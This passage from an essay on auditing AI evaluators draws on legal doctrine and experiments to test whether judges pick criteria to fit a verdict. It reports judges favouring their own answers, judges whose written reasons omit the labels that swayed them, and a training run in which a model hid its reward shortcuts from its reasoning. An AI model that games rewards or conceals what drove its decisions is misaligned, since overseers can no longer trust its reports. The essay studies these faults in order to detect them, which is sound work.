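The replication didn't retest the effect of committing to criteria first. But Tierney and colleagues also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Ebersole, in which parents and people who expected to become parents judged research on whether home care or day care is better for children. Participants found fault with the methods of a study that contradicted their beliefs, unless they had committed to methodological standards beforehand. This bias followed their beliefs even when they wanted the opposite to be true because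 they planned to use day care. So an expectation may be enough to shift people's standards, without a wish for a particular result. That makes the finding easier to apply to a model, which may have no wishes.

### Llewellyn's paired canons

Judges may have the same freedom when they interpret a statute. They often cite canons, which are traditional maxims for reading legal texts. In a 1950 article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn listed 28 pairs of opposing canons in columns headed "thrust" and "parry". Under one canon, a statute can't go beyond its text, but under its partner, a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. Another canon requires courts to give effect to plain language, and its partner makes an exception when the literal meaning would be absurd or defeat the statute's evident purpose. Llewellyn argued that a court can find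 a respectable canon for either result, so the canon it cites doesn't explain why it chose that result.

Justice Antonin Scalia replied in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that most of the pairs don't really conflict. Some of the parries were never accepted canons, and others show only that the thrust isn't absolute. On this view, a canon is one piece of evidence about meaning, which stronger evidence can outweigh. This is a fair answer to the claim that the canons contradict each other, but a weaker answer to the charge that judges choose canons to fit a verdict, because judges still have to decide which evidence is stronger and the canons provide no rule for doing so.

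In *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning* (2005), James Brudney and Corey Ditslear examined several decades of US Supreme Court decisions on workplace law. They found that liberal justices' use of canons tended to go with liberal outcomes, and conservative justices' use with conservative ones. Justices who chose canons to fit a verdict would produce this pattern, but so would honest justices whose different views of how to read statutes tended to lead to different results. The studies of whether courts prefer their own state's law had much the same problem. Past decisions can raise a suspicion that judges choose criteria to fit a verdict, but nobody can rerun those cases with the parties exchanged, as a developer can with an AI evaluator.

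### Favouritism under fixed criteria

The best evidence of favouritism in AI evaluators comes from cases where they had no choice of criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge answers, including their own, against rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. They looked at the criteria that an answer truly failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. The self-preference ratio is

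$$\frac{\text{rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers}}{\text{average rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient with all models, including itself, scores 1. A judge that wrongly passes 6 percent of its own failures and 3 percent of other models' failures scores 2.

On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that a program either passes or fails, most judges scored significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8 and GPT-5 scored 20. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the tests correctly, so its ratio is based on few mistakes and sounds worse than it is. A strong model's remaining failures may also be harder to spot. To check for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all the judges had found them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. On IFEval, where the criteria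 were simple instructions such as using no commas, nearly every ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly different from 1.

HealthBench is closer to the paracetamol case, since many of its criteria need judgement. After allowing for general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of other judges did, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. The two Llama models had ratios below 1, so they judged their own answers more harshly than others'. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that describe faults than for those that describe merits.

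If a developer fixes the criteria in advance, the judge can't choose them to fit a verdict, but it can still apply them more generously to one side. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shrank but did not disappear when they took a majority vote of models from five families, or when they dropped criteria on which judges often disagreed. It was much worse when judges compared two answers directly, and many evaluators write their own criteria in that setting.

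### What authorship labels do to verdicts and reasons

Other researchers keep the answers the same and change what the judge is told about them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), some of the false labels attribute an answer to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. A faithful judge should either ignore the label or say that it changed the verdict. The models tested in *The Silent Judge* (2025) favoured experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950, but their written justifications never mentioned any of these labels. A developer who looks for shopping by reading an evaluator's reasons will therefore probably miss it.

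Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also examined how the reasons change. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, with labels for the type of system that wrote them, with those labels swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge.

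In one test, judges compared pairs of summaries with swapped labels and then learned the true labels. When the judges gave a verdict directly, 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts changed, although the summaries hadn't. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first barely helped. Under a stricter procedure, the judges wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Only 5 to 22 percent of verdicts then changed. Part of this improvement came from the judges calling most pairs ties, which left fewer preferences to reverse. Ties were the right verdict because the summaries in each pair were nearly equal.

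The evidence that the evaluator chose reasons to fit its verdict is weaker than it looks. Its explanations changed a lot even when the verdict stayed the same, but the average distance between them was about 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 already means no similarity, which is implausible for two comments on the same pair of summaries. A separate measure tested whether each explanation sounded more like a description of the system that the swapped label favoured or of the other one. The highest score was about 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The results also had no margins of error.

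A judge that follows labels should shift its verdicts one way under the true labels and the other way when the labels are swapped. Puzzlingly, the judges that gave direct verdicts shifted towards the label when it was true but hardly at all when it was swapped, so the mere presence of a label may have had its own effect. A developer who tests only one arrangement of labels could easily mistake this effect for favouritism.

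Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. Direct verdicts shifted towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift rose to 9 to 14 points when the judges considered the four criteria first. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a superficial impression, for example by crediting length as completeness. Under the strict procedure, the shift was at most 2 points.

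The judge does not choose its criteria in any of these experiments. No published experiment appears to have tested the central question of whether an evaluator that writes its own criteria writes different ones when the favoured label moves from one answer to the other. There are reasons to expect that it would. Chen and colleagues list a class of rubrics designed to separate candidate answers, and some methods, such as OpenRubrics, start with a known winner and work back to the criteria. A model trained on these rubrics has been trained to write criteria that fit a given verdict, and it could do the same for its own preference. Training that rewards only correct verdicts does not discourage this.

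### The label-swap test

A developer can run the missing experiment on their own evaluator, using the design of the police-chief study. The answer being evaluated replaces the applicant's file, and the answer's author replaces the applicant's sex.

1. Collect 200 pairs of answers in which the norms conflict, as accuracy and caution do for A and B. One model, different from any named on the labels, should write both answers in each pair.
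2. Label one answer as the work of the evaluator's own model and the other as the work of a rival. Have the evaluator write its criteria and weights and give a verdict.
3. Swap the labels and repeat in a fresh session, with everything else the same, including the order of the answers.
4. Have a person or a second model, who can't see the labels, score both answers on every criterion the evaluator used.
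5. Compare the criteria and weights from the two sessions.
6. Have the evaluator judge again, with labels visible, using criteria and weights that it fixed before it saw them.

For the paracetamol answers, the record might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a positive score favours A.

| Criterion | Score without labels | Weight when A has the "own model" label | Weight when B has it |
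|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Caution | −2 | 2 | 4 |

With the first set of weights, the weighted average is

$$\frac{3(2)+2(1)+2(-2)}{7}=\frac{4}{7}\approx0.57$$

and A wins. With the second set it is

$$\frac{2(2)+1(1)+4(-2)}{7}=-\frac{3}{7}\approx-0.43$$

and B wins. The scores are the same in both calculations, so the weights alone reversed the verdict. The criteria that favour A had 71 percent of the total weight when A had the label and 43 percent when B had it. A criterion that appears in only one session counts as having a weight of zero in the other.

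One pair proves little, because an evaluator may choose different weights by chance. Across 200 pairs, the results might be:

| Procedure | A wins when A has the label | A wins when B has the label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels visible throughout | 130 | 90 | 20 points |
| Criteria written with labels visible, answers judged with labels hidden | 122 | 92 | 15 points |
| Criteria fixed before the labels appear, answers judged with labels visible | 113 | 103 | 5 points |

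The first row shows that the label affects the verdict, but not how. In the second row, the label can act only through the choice of criteria, so the 15-point difference is the evidence of shopping. In the third row, the label can act only through how the evaluator applies the criteria, which is the kind of bias that Pombal and colleagues measured. The two effects add up to the total here, but they don't have to.

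The developer should check each difference against chance by counting the pairs whose verdict changed. Suppose that in the first row, A won only with the label in 52 pairs and only without it in 12. If the label had no effect, those 64 pairs would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 4. The count of 52 is five standard deviations above the expected 32, so chance is a very poor explanation. In the third row, the split might be 25 to 15, which chance could easily produce. That result wouldn't show whether the evaluator applies fixed criteria fairly, and the developer would need more pairs to find out.

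The test takes 1,200 verdicts, or about $60 at the earlier price of $0.05 each, plus the cost of the separate scoring. The criteria for the third row should come from a session in which the evaluator sees both answers without labels. If it saw only the question, it would lack both the labels and the answers it had in the first row, and the developer couldn't tell which omission had made the difference.

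If the evaluator fails the label-swap test, the easiest remedy is to hide the author's name. This may not be enough, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The test can also miss an evaluator with this ability, which may identify the author by style rather than by the attached name. Having a third model rewrite both answers in the same style reduces the problem, as long as someone checks that the rewriting didn't change the content.

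An evaluator that passes may still choose criteria to favor something other than an author, such as the longer answer or the one the user seems to want. The developer can repeat the test with those cues, for example by padding A in one session and B in the other. This check is especially important for models that have learned to please a grader, and for them the developer can replace the author's name with a note about the grader's supposed preference.

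### When a change of criteria is legitimate

An evaluator that reads the answers before writing its criteria should respond to what they contain. Suppose answer A had mentioned that many cold remedies contain paracetamol. The evaluator then adds a criterion about other medicines, which it might not have written otherwise, and A wins on it. The record would show a criterion that was written after the answers and fits the winner perfectly, but a pharmacist marking the two answers might well have added the same one.

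If an evaluator's criteria decide its verdict, as they should, the winner will always do well on them. A correlation between criteria and verdicts is therefore almost no evidence that the evaluator chose the criteria to fit the verdict. The label-swap test avoids this problem because it leaves the answers unchanged, so their content can't explain a change in the criteria.

Even a label can justify some changes. If the evaluator cannot check a dose, it may reasonably give more credit to a figure from a pharmacist than to one from an unknown source. That justifies raising the answer's score for accuracy, but not giving accuracy more weight or caution less. The developer should therefore examine scores and weights separately, and use labels that carry as little information about quality as possible, such as the names of two similarly able models from different developers rather than "expert"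 and "unknown".

Swapping labels can't show whether the evaluator chose the criterion about cold remedies honestly, because that criterion came from the content. A developer can instead move the sentence about cold remedies from A to B. An evaluator that learned something from the sentence will use the criterion in both versions, and will credit B in the second. If the criterion appears only when A contains the sentence, the evaluator probably favoured A for some other reason.

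## Recording and auditing the choice of norms

The label-swap test compares criteria from two sessions, so it works only if the developer saves them. Any later check on a real verdict also needs saved criteria. Suppose an evaluator approves an answer about paracetamol in December and the answer hurts someone in March. An investigator will want to know which norms the evaluator used. Asking the model again won't recover them, because it may write different criteria this time, and its provider may have replaced it.

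### What a record should hold

A record should let a stranger check the choice of norms and recalculate the verdict. Here is one for the two paracetamol answers, with the weights and scores from the earlier OpenRS example and invented times:

| Item | Entry | Time fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Exact model version, temperature 0 | Before the case |
| Guideline | Version 12 | Before the case |
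| Case | Full text of the question and both answers, with A first | 10:02:00 |
| Redline | Reject more than eight tablets in 24 hours for a healthy adult | 10:02:05, from the question alone |
| Accuracy: used | "Gives correct, specific figures", weight 3 | 10:02:14, with both answers visible |
| Caution: used | "Warns about health conditions and other medicines", weight 3 | 10:02:14 |
| Clarity: used | "Tells the reader what to do", weight 2 | 10:02:14 |
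| Empathy: rejected | The user expresses no distress | 10:02:14 |
| Brevity: rejected | The guideline forbids rewarding length for its own sake | 10:02:14 |
| Scores | Both pass the redline; accuracy 2, caution −2, clarity 1 | 10:02:21 |
| Verdict | A wins by 0.25 | 10:02:22, calculated by code |

The timestamps should come from the program that calls the model, since the model can write a false one. The program should also request the weights and the scores in separate calls, and reject any change to the weights once scoring starts. Even then, the evaluator may have favoured A before it set the weights.

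An evaluator's record of the norms it used and rejected will omit any norm it never considered, such as caution. The guideline can reduce this problem by listing the norms that matter for medical questions and requiring an entry for each, so that a gap is obvious. For anything outside the list, such as what to do after an overdose, the developer still depends on a reader who knows the subject to notice any omission.

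Some facts apply to every case, so the developer can record them once. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes five documentation cards for AI judges, containing 45 questions. The cards cover the context, the criteria, early testing, the final system and how well it works. Several questions bear directly on the choice of norms. They cover how the developer selected and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether the developer changed them after testing. Another covers the model's version and the date of access, because companies may update or withdraw their models without notice.

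Chehbouni and colleagues designed the cards for a fixed evaluation, so the question "What are the evaluation criteria?" has no single answer when the evaluator writes new criteria for each case. A developer can describe the guideline on the card and put the criteria in the case records. The proposal draws on established practice in measurement and documentation, but it includes no experiment on whether the cards improve evaluations.

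### Judging a decision by the reasons given at the time

An auditor who reads the paracetamol record may think A deserved to win, but for a different reason. American courts face this situation when they review government agencies' decisions, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares of the new company but required the managers to surrender theirs for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. The Commission found no fraud or secrecy. It said it was applying principles that courts had established for people in positions of trust.

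The Court found that the earlier cases established no such ban. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order on another ground, the Commission's long experience with reorganisations. The Court accepted that this experience might have justified a strict rule, but the Commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order. The Court said it had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", so it sent the case back.

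Suppose an evaluator prefers answer B because it reads the guideline as putting caution first for all medical questions, when the guideline does so only for users who mention an illness. The auditor may think B deserved to win anyway because A omits cold remedies. Under the *Chenery* approach, the auditor should still record a fault. If auditors substitute better reasons, they will never discover that the evaluator misreads its guideline, and the evaluator will repeat the mistake in cases where it changes the verdict.

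Appeal courts treat the decisions of lower courts differently. They affirm a correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back for the same result would be wasteful. This makes sense for a developer who only needs the right label on one case, but a developer who wants to know whether to trust the evaluator's future choices should use the *Chenery* approach.

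Sending a case back works less well for a model than for an agency. Even an agency can rewrite its reasons and keep the same result, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did before winning the U.S. Supreme Court's second *Chenery* decision (1947), but a model can do this in seconds. The developer should therefore have the evaluator decide the case again in a fresh session, without the old verdict or the auditor's comments.

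Justice Black, dissenting in the first case, thought the Commission's reasons were already clear and that demanding more detail would burden agencies with trivia without making their purpose any clearer. His warning applies even more strongly to language models, which can easily produce pages of plausible explanation. A short record with fixed fields gives an auditor more to check than a long essay.

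### Arbitrary choices and mistaken norms

A reason can be sincere and given at the right time but still be poor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) sets out how courts check the quality of an agency's reasons. A decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A court can't reject a decision merely because it would have chosen differently.

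In that case, the federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Court held that the agency hadn't given an adequate basis and explanation for doing so. Pierce (2026) identifies two faults: the agency failed to consider keeping only the airbag requirement, and it relied on an inconsistent finding of fact.

The Court also applied the same test to dropping a rule as to adopting one. Similarly, an evaluator needs a reason for rejecting a norm as much as for choosing one. "The user expresses no distress" is an adequate reason to leave out empathy, if it is true. "Caution is not relevant" would be arbitrary for a question about the maximum dose of a drug that can destroy the liver.

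Courts are stricter about which law applies. In *Chenery*, the Court said an order can't stand if the agency misunderstood the law, but courts must respect an agency's judgement on matters Congress entrusted to it. Bolinder (2026) insists in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that a court must first decide for itself whether the agency acted within its legal authority, and only then ask whether the decision was arbitrary.

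An auditor can follow the same order:

1. Did the guideline allow or require these norms in this case? The auditor answers this afresh and counts any departure as a fault.
2. Did the evaluator apply them reasonably? The auditor accepts any score that a competent pharmacist might have given.

If the guideline sets a range for the weights, a weight outside that range fails at the first step. If the guideline leaves the weights open, they are assessed at the second step.

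The choice of norms should be checked more strictly than the score, because a mistaken score usually affects one case, while a misreading of when caution applies can affect every case of that kind. Two auditors should separately decide which norms the guideline calls for. If they often disagree, the guideline is probably unclear, and the evaluator's choice of one reading shouldn't count as an error. If there is no guideline, auditors can check only whether the score follows from the norms the evaluator chose.

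The legal reasons for leniency at the second step apply less well to AI evaluators. Courts defer to agencies partly because Congress gave them the decision and partly because they have expertise. A developer can take a decision back from an evaluator at any time, and should assume the evaluator has expertise only where tests have shown it. If the evaluator is bad at scoring answers about children's doses, the auditor should check those scores afresh too.

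### Whether the recorded criteria produced the verdict

The main objection to auditing records is that the criteria in them may not have caused the verdict. The evaluator may have preferred answer A for its confident tone and then recorded accuracy as its criterion. A developer can test for this by rerunning the decision, whereas courts can't rerun an agency's decision and so normally take its stated reasons as its real ones.

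If ordinary code calculates the verdict, the weights and scores do cause it in a mechanical sense. But the evaluator could have chosen the scores to produce the verdict it wanted. To check, the developer can remove one criterion at a time, have the evaluator score the answers again in a fresh session, and compare the result with what the original scores predict:

| Criteria kept | Verdict predicted from the record |
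|---|---|
| All three | A by 0.25 |
| Caution and clarity | B by 0.8 |
| Accuracy and clarity | A by 1.6 |
| Accuracy and caution | Tie |

Without accuracy, B should win. Suppose the evaluator now scores caution at −1 instead of −2 and clarity at 2 instead of 1. The total becomes

$$\frac{3(-1)+2(2)}{5}=0.2$$

and A wins again. The answers and the remaining criteria haven't changed, so the new scores suggest that the evaluator was protecting a preference for A. One case could be chance. The developer should repeat the original version several times to see how much the scores normally vary, and then look for a pattern over a few hundred cases.

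Reversing a criterion is a stronger change than removing it. If "gives correct, specific figures" becomes "gives no specific figures", the score of 2 should become −2, and B should win by 1.25. But a well-trained model may not reward an answer for withholding useful information, so if its verdict doesn't switch, it hasn't necessarily ignored the criterion. For norms that matter to safety, the results of removing a criterion are easier to interpret.

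Another test is to give a second evaluator the question, the answers, the criteria and the weights, but not the first evaluator's scores, reasons or verdict. The rate at which the two agree needs to be compared with the rate when the second evaluator has only the question and answers. If they agree on 180 of 200 cases with the criteria and 146 without them, the criteria account for much of the decision. If they agree on 150 with the criteria and 146 without them, either the first evaluator's verdicts depend on something else or its criteria are too vague to guide another evaluator.

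### Experiments with reversed answers and criteria

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran reversal tests on medical cases from HealthBench. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, returned a pass or a fail for one criterion at a time.

The first test varied the answers. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7 percent of pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4 percent, and failed the first and passed the second in 17.8 percent. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would get 25 percent of pairs right, so the judge was not much better than chance.

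They then kept the answers and reversed the criteria. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8 percent of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers from Llama. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the answer under both the criterion and its reverse. Some of those verdicts may have been correct. For example, if a criterion requires advice to take a drug with food and its reverse requires advice to take it on an empty stomach, an answer that doesn't mention food fails both.

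The judge is also a small, old model, and a current one would probably do much better. Some of the inconsistency is random because the team ran its models at a temperature of 1. The experiment is still worth copying because it is cheap and a developer can run it on the evaluator they intend to use.

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a criterion could predict the judge's verdict. They trained a small classifier, PubMedBERT, to predict pass or fail without seeing the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 0.50. The criteria that answers failed tended to be longer and used words such as "not" and "fail" more often.

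This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. If most answers don't mention cold remedies, anyone who has seen many results can predict that an answer will fail a criterion about cold remedies, even when the judge is perfect. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran the reversal tests partly to rule it out. To separate the two explanations, a developer can apply each criterion to several answers that a person has already marked. A sound judge will pass some and fail others under the same wording.

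To run the test on an evaluator that compares two answers, the developer should label the answers A and B at random. The criteria alone then shouldn't predict which letter wins. If they do so well over 50 percent of the time, either the criteria refer to the answers, as in "Response B omits the daily maximum", or the labels weren't random. When the evaluator accepts or rejects a single item, criteria written after reading it can also reveal the verdict. For example, the evaluator may write "Contains no insults" only when it has found an insult. That can be a legitimate response to the content, so the developer should compare the result with the result for criteria written before the evaluator saw the item.

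### Whether written reasoning reflects the decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a developer may not find the real basis of a verdict there. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. The judges in *The Silent Judge* likewise never mentioned the labels that had affected their verdicts.

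Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Language about shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent.

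Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, so that there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would report a modest improvement.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Removing such penalties may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that reward training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward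 doesn't assess the reasoning directly.

An evaluator in training could learn the same habit as Google's model, although that model was solving tasks rather than judging answers. If a developer penalises the evaluator for recording "A comes from our own model" as a reason, it may stop recording the reason but still favour that model's answers. The developer should instead use the recorded reason to find the fault, then fix it by hiding the author's name or changing the guideline. *RightDiff* found that rewarding an evaluator for citing the right evidence improved its verdicts, which is in some tension with this advice. A developer who trains on stated evidence should keep the removal and reversal tests out of the reward so that they remain an independent check.

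Written reasoning is still useful as a lead. Anthropic's alignment researchers read it cautiously when they investigate why a model misbehaved, and they also check how the behaviour changed in similar runs or in runs with one element removed. An auditor can investigate a suspicious record the same way.

### How many records to read

No one can read every record from a million cases, so the auditor has to take a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 300 records at random and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

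$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of faulty choices is no higher than about 1 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of records. At a rate of 1 percent, a million cases would still include 10,000 faulty choices.

| Faults found in 300 records | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
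|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

These limits hold only if the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor catches only 60 percent of them, finding no faults in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true fault rate of about 1.7 percent. The developer can estimate the catch rate by planting records with known faults among the real ones. The result applies only to the evaluator that produced the records, so a new model version or guideline requires a new sample.

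Random samples often miss rare faults, even serious ones. In the earlier example, 2,000 of a million requests concerned medicine doses. A random sample of 300 requests would contain 0.6 of them on average, and 55 percent of such samples would contain none. If the evaluator wrongly rejected caution in a tenth of the dose cases, or 200 in all, the sample would have about a 6 percent chance of including any of those errors.

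Reading more random records is an expensive solution. To show with the same confidence that the overall rate is below 0.01 percent, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean records. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work. If the auditor instead draws 30 records from the dose cases alone, the chance of finding at least one of the faults is

$$1-0.9^{30}\approx96\%$$

and the reading takes two and a half hours.

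Good candidates for targeted samples include cases where an error could injure someone, where the evaluator used or withheld a veto, or where a second evaluator disagreed, as well as narrow verdicts such as the 0.25 in the paracetamol record. The evaluator shouldn't choose which records to send for review, because it may be most confident about the norms it misunderstands.

The auditor must keep the targeted results separate from the random ones when estimating the overall rate. Suppose 30 of 300 dose records and 3 of 300 other records contain faults. Pooling them gives a rate of 5.5 percent, but dose cases are only 0.2 percent of the traffic, so the estimate should be

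$$0.002(10\%)+0.998(1\%)\approx1.02\%$$

A targeted sample also depends on someone having thought of the danger. A search for drug names will miss a user who asks "how many of these can I take?" about a photograph of a packet. The random sample may turn up such a case, and the auditor can then include similar ones in the next targeted search.

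## Turning repeated choices into standing norms

An audit of the paracetamol evaluator might show that it put caution above accuracy in 37 of 40 cases where the user mentioned an illness, and that the pharmacist who read the records agreed. The developer can let the evaluator keep making this choice case by case, or write it into the guideline. Waiting for cases before writing norms saves money, because the developer pays only for norms that have been needed in practice. But the evaluator then judges the first cases without a norm, and a mistake in them may shape later ones.

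### Davis on narrowing discretion

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, studied how officials such as police officers and prosecutors decide individual cases. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969) he accepted that government can't work without discretion, and sought to remove only the unnecessary part. Officials can confine discretion by setting its limits, usually with rules. They can structure it by controlling how someone decides within those limits, for example through published policies, reasons and precedents. They can check it by having another person review the decision.

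A limit of eight tablets confines the dose evaluator. Requiring it to look for a matching default and record its reasons structures its choice, and an audit checks that choice. Davis also thought agencies should make rules earlier than they usually did, without waiting for the legislature to write clearer statutes. A rule didn't have to be general, because an agency could settle one hypothetical case and leave the rest open. A developer could likewise write a rule that an answer to someone with liver disease must tell them to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking paracetamol, without yet writing a rule about pregnancy.

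### Norms made one case at a time

Courts make norms by deciding disputes. Under precedent, later courts generally have to follow earlier decisions on the same point, even when the judges would have decided differently. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that a past case can serve either as a rule or as an example. Suppose the evaluator preferred the more cautious answer for a user with liver disease. If that verdict is treated as a rule, it might mean that caution comes first whenever a user mentions an illness, even a cold, whereas an example would cover only cases that resemble this one. If the developer stores the verdict without saying which was meant, the evaluator has to choose.

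Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, explains how rules and cases work together. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park leaves it unclear whether bicycles and roller skates are banned. Each time judges decide an unclear case, they can compare the next one with it. If a court had allowed bicycles and banned mopeds, judges considering electric bicycles would start by comparing them with both.

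Caputo adds the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that people can agree on the result of a case while disagreeing about the reason. A pharmacist and a company lawyer may both prefer B for a patient with liver disease, the pharmacist because it prevents harm and the lawyer because it reduces liability. Caputo therefore suggests that when people choose principles for a model, a language model should write examples of each principle in use, and people should mark the ones that match what they meant. He concedes that a model may write mostly typical examples, even though the disputes are about unusual ones, and that someone must still decide which decisions outweigh others. Nobody had tested the proposal when he made it. A developer with audit records can at least start from real disputes.

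Government agencies can also make norms through single cases, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in its second *Chenery* decision (1947). After the first decision, the Securities and Exchange Commission again refused to let a company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation, this time relying on its own experience and its reading of the statute. No general rule had forbidden the purchases, but the Court upheld the order. It said that an agency may not have foreseen a problem, may know too little about it to set a firm rule, or may find it too varied for any rule to capture. The Court therefore left the choice between a general rule and case-by-case decisions mainly to the agency.

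The Commission held the managers to a norm that it announced after they had acted. The Court replied that this happens in every case that raises a new legal question, and that the harm of applying a norm retroactively must be weighed against the harm of a result that defeats the statute. Justice Jackson, dissenting, objected that no law had prohibited the purchases when the managers made them. The objection to criteria written after the fact matters when an evaluator judges people's work, but hardly at all when it compares a model's drafts in training.

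### Early mistakes that harden

A model that follows precedent repeats an early mistake as readily as a good decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured how strongly recorded decisions influence a model. They took 65 requests, such as refund claims, that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied under paraphrases of nine real policies. They showed the model each request with three nearly identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points. The rise was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

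The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison. The recorded decisions accounted for much of the precedents' influence, even when the facts contradicted them, whereas a lawyer would hope that precedents work through their facts. The effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request.

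Suppose an evaluator is evenly split on a question about doses. Its first three verdicts will all go the same way by chance one time in four. Suppose it then retrieves those verdicts as precedents, and opposite sets of precedents produce rates 42 percentage points apart, centered on 50 percent. It will then decide similar cases the same way about 71 percent of the time. To a later auditor, this will look like a settled view.

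Some systems build precedents automatically. *CyberJurors* (2026), which simulates juries for e-commerce disputes, has a language model turn past verdicts into guidelines and retrieves them for later cases. The evidence that precedents improve accuracy is weak. In *DA-RAC* (2026), precedents chosen to match each case raised an AI judge's accuracy from 70 to 91 percent, while fixed sets of precedents lowered it to between 52 and 67 percent. But the correct label was the same in all 50 test cases, so anything that pushed the judge towards that label would have raised its accuracy. A developer should use only reviewed decisions as precedents and keep unreviewed verdicts out of the evaluator's context.

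### Disagreement over 56 rules

Before making a choice a norm, a developer needs to know whether evaluators will interpret the norm the same way. He et al. tested this using 56 rules they adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude and real conversations between users and a chatbot. Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) judged whether each chatbot reply complied with each rule. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, then applied the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

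For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel lacked consensus in more than half of the conversations. Consensus here means that all five models agreed, which is a demanding test. If each model independently departed from the usual reading only 13 percent of the time, the panel would still fail to agree in half of all cases. To separate a lone dissenter from a real split, He and colleagues also measured entropy. If a share $p$ of the judgements are "yes", the entropy is

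$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 for a split of four to one and 0.97 for three to two.

The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models disagreed about it in 94 percent of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, so roughly half of the disputes must have split three to two. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a cake recipe and gets one, the reply doesn't recognise any right, and it's unclear from the rule whether that omission is a breach. A developer can prevent this kind of dispute by stating when a norm applies.

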